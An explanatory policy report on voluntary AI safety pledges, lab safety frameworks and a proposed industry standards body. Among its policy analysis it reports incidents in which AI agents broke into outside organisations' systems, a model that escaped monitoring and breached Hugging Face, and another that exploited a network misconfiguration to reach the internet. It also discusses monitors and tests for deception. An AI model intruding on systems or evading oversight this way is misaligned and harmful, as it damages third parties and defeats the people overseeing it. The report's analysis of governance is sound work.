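A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so a low score does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and labs have good reasons to keep quiet about how they guard their weights. A high score can also mislead. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of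 some abuse.

An earlier survey reached similar conclusions from different evidence. In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Her more favourable view of red-teaming fits the scores, since the first seven companies averaged 57% on it and the eight that joined in September averaged 21%.

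### Which promises companies kept

All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. The same commitment covers both kinds of reporting, and a company can fulfill either part by publishing a document. Describing a model's abilities helps sell it, while a safety evaluation costs more to produce and may put buyers off.

Vague wording does not explain the low scores very well. "Advancing AI safety research" is a very vague promise, and twelve companies met that indicator, presumably because almost any research paper would count. An insider-threat programme is much more specific, and at most two companies showed evidence of one. Vagueness made some promises easier to keep, or at least harder to break. It was more of a problem for checking compliance, since companies and the public could interpret the same words differently.

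Secrecy explains part of the failure on security but not the poor record on rewards for reporting flaws. A company that offers a reward has every reason to advertise it, because a reward nobody knows about attracts no reports. Yet half the signatories scored zero. Salesforce cited its existing reward scheme as proof that it had kept this promise, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. These results are the study's best evidence that companies neglected a promise rather than kept it privately.

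Cost probably matters too, though its effect can't be separated from that of secrecy using these scores. Guarding weights against a company's own staff is expensive and slows daily work, while joining a forum costs little. All sixteen companies got the point for belonging to a forum because they had joined NIST's consortium, but only seven belonged to one that demonstrably shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements with the American institute.

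The best predictor of a company's score was membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry body. Its six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The first seven signatories also did better than the September group, averaging 69% against 45%. This gap would fit the joint-drafting hypothesis if the first seven had more influence over the text. But six of them were also the forum's members, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already matched the commitments more closely. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, no better than several later signatories.

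All sixteen companies accepted nearly identical wording and none faced penalties for noncompliance, yet their scores ranged from 13% to 83%. Agreement between governments and companies was not enough to ensure compliance, or at least to get companies to demonstrate it. It may still have helped, but nobody has scored a comparable text written by the government alone, and nobody knows what these companies would have done without any commitments.

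### Seoul and its deadline

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven included xAI, Mistral, the Korean firms Samsung and Naver, and Zhipu from China, so the Seoul commitments had a much wider geographical reach.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company would set its own thresholds for when a severe risk became intolerable, and it would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The signatories also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where information was dangerous or commercially sensitive.

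A pledge to publish a framework by a given date is easy to check, unlike most of the White House promises. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, only twelve companies worldwide had published a frontier safety policy, according to the paper on emergency preparedness in China. At least four of the original sixteen Seoul signatories had therefore not published one, so at most three-quarters met the deadline. The true share is probably lower, because companies outside the original group have also published policies.

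That is still a respectable result for a voluntary text. A clear task and a public deadline probably helped, but writing a framework is also easier than carrying out the security measures promised in 2023. Publishing one fulfils only the first part of the pledge. Companies also pledged to hold back a model that exceeds the threshold, which is harder, and outsiders can judge whether they have done so only if they know what the company's tests found.

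The governments did little to press the companies that were late. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, their *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* praised the earlier meetings but only "note[d]" the voluntary commitments launched at them. Naming the companies that had missed the deadline was the only penalty available, and it would have had almost no downside.

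The promise of openness led to a dispute over timing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but published the model card, which describes a model and its safety tests, only weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had called the March release experimental, replied that it was keeping its commitments.

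The Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing test results, so Google could reasonably argue that it had complied with the wording. The parliamentarians had the stronger argument about the purpose of the pledge, because information about a model's dangers is most useful before people start using it. They could embarrass the company, but no one had the authority to settle the dispute.

### The White House accord of 2026

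President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which labs had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign. It is unclear whether these three refused to sign or were not asked to. It is also unclear which side drafted the one-page accord.

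The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

- Controls inside the company monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
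- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

The promise about hacking is the easiest to test. Another intrusion like those of the summer would clearly break it, and the victim would have a reason to report the intrusion. Outsiders will find the audits harder to judge. The accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The auditor would check whether the controls work as the company intended and report to the board, and the company could keep its promise without publishing any findings.

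*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises one of its terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding". He was also considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not specify how it would work.

The companies have signed the accord, but no other part of it is complete. They also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described as a starting point for the whole industry. Each company could show progress by naming its auditor and the members of its board committee, neither of which would help an attacker.

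### The Paris call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Sources disagree on who signed it. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports six governments and ten companies, as does a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, which Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) summarises.

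France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain are on both lists. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone are only on the Dutch list, and the Japanese company Sakana AI is only on the other. The nine governments on the Dutch list are France and the eight whose leaders attended, according to the French communiqué quoted in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The Dutch ministry may have listed everyone present. The call is open to new signatories, so some governments may also have joined late.

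OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

The developers make firmer promises on some points than on others. They "commit" to disclosing known risks and to building mechanisms that can shut down a model within their control, including during training and internal use. But they only "acknowledge" the danger that someone will strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, and "recognize the importance" of monitoring and internal testing.

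Developers also commit to supporting independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A lab that already lets a government institute test its models could say that it complies without changing anything.

Governments also committed to giving whistleblowers confidential channels and recognised the need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. All signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If they do, readers could compare labs directly, which was impossible for most of the 2023 commitments.

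Seeking the companies' consent may have weakened the Paris text. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. The Paris text cites that appeal as groundwork but leaves testing largely to the developers' judgement. Different groups of governments backed the two texts, so the companies may not be the only reason for the difference. The September appeal was also easier to write because none of its signatories would have to submit a model for testing.

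The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris call lacked enforcement power. The call also sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, said it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments. As with the accord, the signatories have yet to carry out what they signed. The first clear evidence of progress would be a repository containing results, but they set no date for opening one.

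### Do pledges prepare the ground for law?

Supporters of voluntary pledges can argue that the pledges were meant to be temporary. The companies that made pledges in 2023 promised to follow them until regulation arrived, and the 2026 accord allows for its measures to become law later. Companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment before legislators write one into law. A pledge can also cover companies in several countries, which few national laws do easily.

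The Seoul pledge is the best support for this argument. Its central requirement, a safety framework, reappeared in the EU's code of practice and then in some American state laws. Regulators could ask for one in 2025 partly because several labs had already written theirs. But the labs' own policies had introduced the idea before Seoul, so the pledge may have done more to spread it than to create it.

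The White House pledges are a less encouraging example. The first companies made commitments that were meant to apply until regulation came, but more than three years later, the White House accord of 2026 was again voluntary. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of action when a company has changed nothing. If legislators believe companies have acted, a pledge delays the legislation it was supposed to prepare the way for.

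Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made a similar objection to the Paris call in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. He said it would never work without regulators to follow up, "because it hasn't worked before", though he did not object to its content. His claim seems too sweeping given the 2023 scores, since some companies documented most of what they had promised. But it fairly describes the companies that did not, which faced no consequences.

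Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what counts as success, assign duties that suit each company's role, and require public evidence. A 2024 White House pledge against AI-generated sexual images gave Meta and Microsoft different duties to suit their platforms. Anthropic has a web page that lists each of its commitments alongside what it says it has done. Any signatory could publish a similar page, but neither 2026 text requires it.

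In one clause of the Paris call, the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under those authorities' oversight. Where a government has neither written nor recognised a standard for frontier models, the clause requires nothing of a lab. It could become much stronger, with no change to its wording, if governments wrote or recognised such standards.

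## Safety frameworks each lab writes for itself

The safety frameworks that labs write for themselves contain the most detailed rules on what a lab must do when its models become dangerous. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to have one, but each company chooses its own criteria. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and had issued nine versions by July 2026.

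A lab that writes its own safety framework can delete a rule it dislikes, so if companies neglect standards that one side wrote alone, the neglect should be easy to find in these frameworks. The record from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic dropped its central pledge, while OpenAI twice stopped training some of its best models so that it could work on safety.

### Threshold, test, safeguard, decision

A framework sets a capability threshold, a test for it, a safeguard that the lab must apply when a model reaches it, and a rule for deciding whether to go ahead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a threshold called "High" for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches it if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI runs evaluations to check whether a model may have reached that level. If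 it has, the company must secure the model against theft and have protections against misuse in place before release.

At OpenAI, everyone who decides which safeguards are enough works for the company or sits on its board. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees those leaders.

OpenAI also tracks cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Its thresholds for these attacks are quite specific, while the table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no entry for cyberattacks.

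| Framework | Cyber threshold | What the lab must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Secure the model; guard against misuse before release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
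| Anthropic | None | Nothing specific to cyberattacks |

The same model could therefore halt development at OpenAI and trigger no specific duty at Anthropic. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability, as its incidents in the summer of 2026 showed, but its policy does not specify a result that would oblige it to act. The policy's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned AI, and automated research.

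Labs also test their models differently. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind tries to give models extra software and other aids during evaluations, to estimate what products built on them could do. Because of such choices, two labs with identical thresholds could reach different conclusions.

### What older industries would add

Ziosi and colleagues, some of whom work at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The standards included ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO 14971, which covers medical devices. They compared the texts and did not score the companies on quality or compliance.

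ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The labs' frameworks start from what a model can do, and rarely explain how a test result translates into likelihood or severity. If a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, the lab may conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, but a reader can't tell how much more likely a serious attack has become. The reader also can't tell whether "High" means the same amount of risk for biological weapons as for cyberattacks.

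The labs seldom justify where they put their thresholds, which are mostly descriptions of dangerous situations. In aviation, by contrast, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours. AI labs would struggle to defend a comparable figure today because they don't have decades of accident records to draw on, as aviation does. But labs could at least explain how they chose their thresholds and how uncertain they are about them.

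Ziosi and colleagues also found that most frameworks do not clearly promise enough staff and money to carry them out. In 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. OpenAI's framework could stay the same whether or not the team was disbanded.

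The frameworks have useful features that general risk standards lack. Anthropic and Microsoft, for example, used quick checks to decide when a model needed more thorough testing. Some labs included outside stress tests or procedures for reporting incidents. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the frameworks' approach with that of the general standards.

Anthropic's 2026 policy has since filled one of the gaps by requiring the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must estimate the risk remaining after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. But the same rewrite also removed the policy's best-known promise.

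### The pledge Anthropic gave up

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). If the safeguards were not ready, the company would have to stop.

Anthropic had already loosened smaller rules. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses, which are still listed on its revisions page (Anthropic, 2026). One round of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter one had led to rushed work. Few companies would publish such a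 list voluntarily, but Anthropic itself decided that the deadline it had missed was too tight.

Anthropic (2026) announced the complete rewrite on 24 February. It said it ended the pledge because of a collective action problem. If one lab paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the lab that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own.

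Some critics replied that Anthropic had presented the original pledge as unconditional. They argued that if it had meant to pause only when others did, it could have said so from the start. Defenders of the change pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. The defenders are right about the policy's text, but a pledge that lapses when competitors are careless gives the public much less than the original appeared to offer.

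GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. GovAI welcomes the risk reports, though they rely largely on self-reporting, and worries that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Promises that depend on rivals

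Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If all its competitors at the same level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them.

Both promises apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might fall well short of that threshold. In that case, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections and would "strongly consider" a pause, but has not promised one.

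In the game between two labs, cheating is the better choice even if the rival complies. Anthropic says it would comply if it could be sure its rivals would. If that is true, reliable evidence about other labs' compliance could partly replace a fine as a reason to comply. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions apply.

OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not increase, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI itself decides whether overall risk has increased.

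The two labs' clauses could weaken each other even if both companies followed their own policies. If a third lab released a dangerous model with poor safeguards and OpenAI relaxed its own in response, Anthropic would no longer have evidence that all its competitors were careful, so its promise to match them would lapse as well.

### Thresholds that move

In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that crossing the threshold was becoming difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The policy then had separate thresholds for automating entry-level research and for dramatically accelerating AI progress.

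The July 2026 version has only the much higher threshold that also governs the promises to delay. It excludes cases where overall progress is constant or slowing, even if AI has made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic says it wants to detect the beginning of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI progress feeds on itself, and that this has proved hard to define. That may be a good reason, but the company still replaced a threshold with a higher one as its models approached it, and nobody outside its governing bodies had to agree.

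Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI's April 2025 revision of the framework no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. To be covered under the new criteria, a risk must, among other things, be measurable, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Manipulation that changes opinions over several years would be unlikely to qualify.

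Anthropic has added some outside checks. Reviewers with no financial interest in the company must examine a nearly unredacted risk report if it covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information. They may publish their disagreements. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures but, like an ISO 42001 audit, does not assess whether the resulting level of risk is acceptable.

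Both companies also keep separate documents for legal requirements. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the EU in May 2026. The *Frontier Governance Framework* calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of OpenAI's approach, but notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently (OpenAI, 2026). A regulator who enforces the legal document would not necessarily be enforcing the company's own rules.

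### How the form spread

Other labs adopted the form of Anthropic's policy even though no law required it, some after promising at Seoul to publish a framework. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for choosing risks. Like MCP, the format spread without joint drafting, but a lab could copy it with little effort and still choose its own thresholds.

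The Frontier Model Forum is the main place where the leading labs compare their frameworks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were its first members, and Amazon and Meta had joined by the end of 2024. It set up a fund for safety research with an initial $10 million, which is small compared with its members' budgets. It also publishes technical reports on what safety frameworks contain. OpenAI names the Forum as one source of feedback when it decides which risks to track.

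Ziosi and colleagues, citing the forum's 2024 work, report that frameworks increasingly share a structure but differ in terminology, processes and implementation. The forum may have helped spread that structure, although labs could also copy one another's published policies. The forum has not brought the labs' requirements very close together, since two founding members still disagree on whether cyberattacks need a threshold.

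### Labs that stopped themselves

OpenAI first wrote in August 2026 that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Its new monitoring system added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covered.

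These were real costs, and the framework explains some of them. It required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI suspected on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and by 18 August it had allowed some work on the model to continue under stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification on 1 September and described stronger safeguards for release. OpenAI can argue that it followed its rule, but it also wrote the safeguards that allowed work to continue.

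The framework had not prevented the original accident. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it thought most dangerous and had not been monitoring the model that escaped. The company concluded that it needed to go beyond the existing framework, so some of the August measures were new rules written after the accident.

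On 20 September another model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the company holding back a model when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

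Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic's written policy by then required a delay only in narrow circumstances, so this one was probably voluntary.

These decisions are good evidence that labs sometimes make sacrifices for safety without a jointly written standard, but weaker evidence that their own frameworks led them to do so. OpenAI had just had a public failure that harmed an outside party, and on 2 August the EU had gained the power to fine it. Another break-in could have harmed the company more than losing a few weeks of training. The companies are also the main source for what they paused and for how long.

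According to InfoCom, OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had given a similar reason for ending its pledge.

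## The labs' plan for a standards authority of their own

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a common standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Each member could then find out whether the others apply comparable safeguards. The original proposal included federal oversight, but the companies decided to go ahead on their own after a draft executive order stalled.

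### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed an American body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees US stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of its funding, and the federal government would oversee it. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

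The body would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks, and any model that met them would count as a frontier model. At first, labs would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it showed signs of deception or tried to get around its safeguards. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market.

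Hassabis expected the labs to advise on the first tests. Later the body would write its own tests and keep them secret, because a lab that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without making the model safer. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed mandatory audits and a public power to block releases. Hassabis's plan could eventually keep a dangerous model off the American market too, but only after a voluntary trial. The trial would let testers find bad tests before they block safe models, but it would depend on the labs' goodwill while nobody can compel them.

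Amodei added a voluntary plan on 12 September, in an essay urging the industry to slow down. The first of the plan's three steps would place independent evaluators inside the labs with access much like an employee's, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for its rivals.

### The stalled executive order

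Three days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing the plan.

Officials drafted an executive order, but it went no further. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Both articles relay reporting by the technology news site The Information. Both explanations may be right, since the two executives' opposition could have cost the order support among officials.

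The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach a consensus in the industry before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. Consensus will be hard to reach. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products. If the consensus has to include Meta, he can keep the government out by continuing to disagree.

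Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would proceed without government oversight. OpenAI's confirmation is the firmest evidence for the project, as most of the details come from unnamed people.

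A federal overseer with the power to reject rules would have made Hassabis's standards body a form of joint drafting. SAFA would write its standards unilaterally, even if it consulted officials. Asianet Newsable reports that some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later.

### What the labs have settled so far

SAFA would write guidelines for reporting safety incidents and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would define how labs should meet their voluntary commitments and set qualifications for independent auditors. This would be useful because the Seoul commitments and the White House accord left such details to each company.

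In September the working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought the American institute, CAISI, lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. OpenAI had called in June for a stronger CAISI. More public money for CAISI would address the shortage without giving the labs control of the tests, but the labs can't provide that money.

Which developers would belong is also unclear. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations was not expected to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to judge whether they had.

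According to Asianet Newsable, the group considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, for chief executive. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the model-testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but each has a potential conflict of interest, because METR could be one of the auditors whose qualifications SAFA defines and OpenAI would have to follow SAFA's standards. ETV Bharat says the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 says some of the candidates had not yet heard from them.

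The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A news aggregator has claimed that it formally launched in October, but neither the companies nor major news organisations appear to have confirmed this. In early December, SAFA was still best described as a plan. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI efforts in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind. He has said he will devote more time to policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

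The White House accord is moving faster. On 3 December its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will also aim for an independent board committee to review compliance by the January date. SAFA's three founders are signatories, so they will probably choose their auditors before SAFA can decide who is qualified. It would then be awkward for SAFA to set qualifications that its founders' auditors failed to meet.

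### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA's authority comes from a 1938 act of Congress that allows private associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, and to police their members under its supervision. FINRA took on this role in 2007, when the existing association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Most firms that trade securities for the public have to join. Their fees, which depend partly on revenue and trading volume, pay for much of FINRA's work.

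FINRA inspects firms and can demand documents and testimony. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules, and the firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC inspects FINRA, must approve most important rule changes, and can amend the rules itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision.

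| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Delegated by Congress | Federal requirement after a voluntary trial | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary review, later compulsory for frontier models in the US | Voluntary, terms unsettled |
| Funding | Mainly fees from firms | Mostly industry | Not reported |
| Examinations | By its own staff | Tests before release, with federal agencies | By outside testers, perhaps also by SAFA |
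| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release for a model that fails | Not specified |
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |

Expulsion from FINRA is a severe penalty because most brokers can't do business with the public without membership. A lab expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models, so the expected penalty for breaking SAFA's rules would start close to zero. Members could agree by contract to pay fines and admit inspectors, but a lab would leave once a fine cost it more than membership was worth.

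SAFA could still help labs that would comply if they knew their rivals were, because shared auditors could tell them whether their rivals were complying. Anthropic says it is one such lab. SAFA's approval could also gain force, as the UL mark did, if insurers or large customers began to ask for it.

### Can labs pay for their own examiners?

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies earn their money. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate those bonds, so an agency that gives harsh ratings can lose customers to a more lenient one. This payment model undermined public trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis.

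SAFA could have this problem even if it set good qualifications for auditors. If five firms qualify and each lab chooses its own, every auditor has a reason to be lenient. FINRA avoids some of this pressure because a broker cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. Hassabis's single body would have the same advantage, but SAFA might not if it left the testing to others. SAFA could reduce the pressure by assigning auditors to labs or rotating them.

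Hassabis wants industry money because a body that tests the largest models needs expensive computing power and staff whom the labs also want to hire. His plan relies on independent experts on the board to protect the body's judgement. FINRA goes further and requires its public governors to outnumber those from industry. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this may not be enough, because public members can gradually develop conflicts of interest too.

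An honest auditor also needs access to the model. Labs now grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, and can refuse it for the next one. A majority of public members on SAFA's board would not change this arrangement.

### The "cartel" charge

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a post quoted by The Straits Times, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Cohere competes with these labs, so it has an interest in how the dispute is settled.

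aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model is allowed to pass it. Hassabis's suggestion of tests to ensure that models reason in text that people can read could have this effect. The rule serves safety by helping inspectors see why a model did something. But it could exclude a rival whose models reason in some other form, and the founders would have no commercial reason to find an alternative test.

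Hassabis exempts models below the frontier, including those from startups and universities, and says any lab that reaches the benchmarks can join. This protects a small company only until it catches up, when it comes under rules that its established competitors helped to write. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear that developers of open models might have little say in the standards.

The charge is stronger against a compulsory system than against SAFA as planned. A voluntary body cannot keep Cohere's models off the market, and its early demands would fall mostly on its founders. SAFA could exclude a competitor only if customers, insurers or the government began to require its approval. That requirement would also make its standards effective. Giving competitors a real vote on the thresholds and a way to appeal would therefore matter more as SAFA gained influence.

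### Testing together and slowing down together

American antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree to do. Holland & Knight warns that if labs agreed to slow development, a court could treat this under the Sherman Act as an agreement to restrict output or delay innovation. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection.

Sharing information about security threats carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* calls that statement a useful model for AI but notes that it does not settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Labs also cannot rely on the government's general guidelines on collaboration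 between competitors, which the Biden administration withdrew in December 2024. aicentral reported in July 2026 that the agencies had not replaced them.

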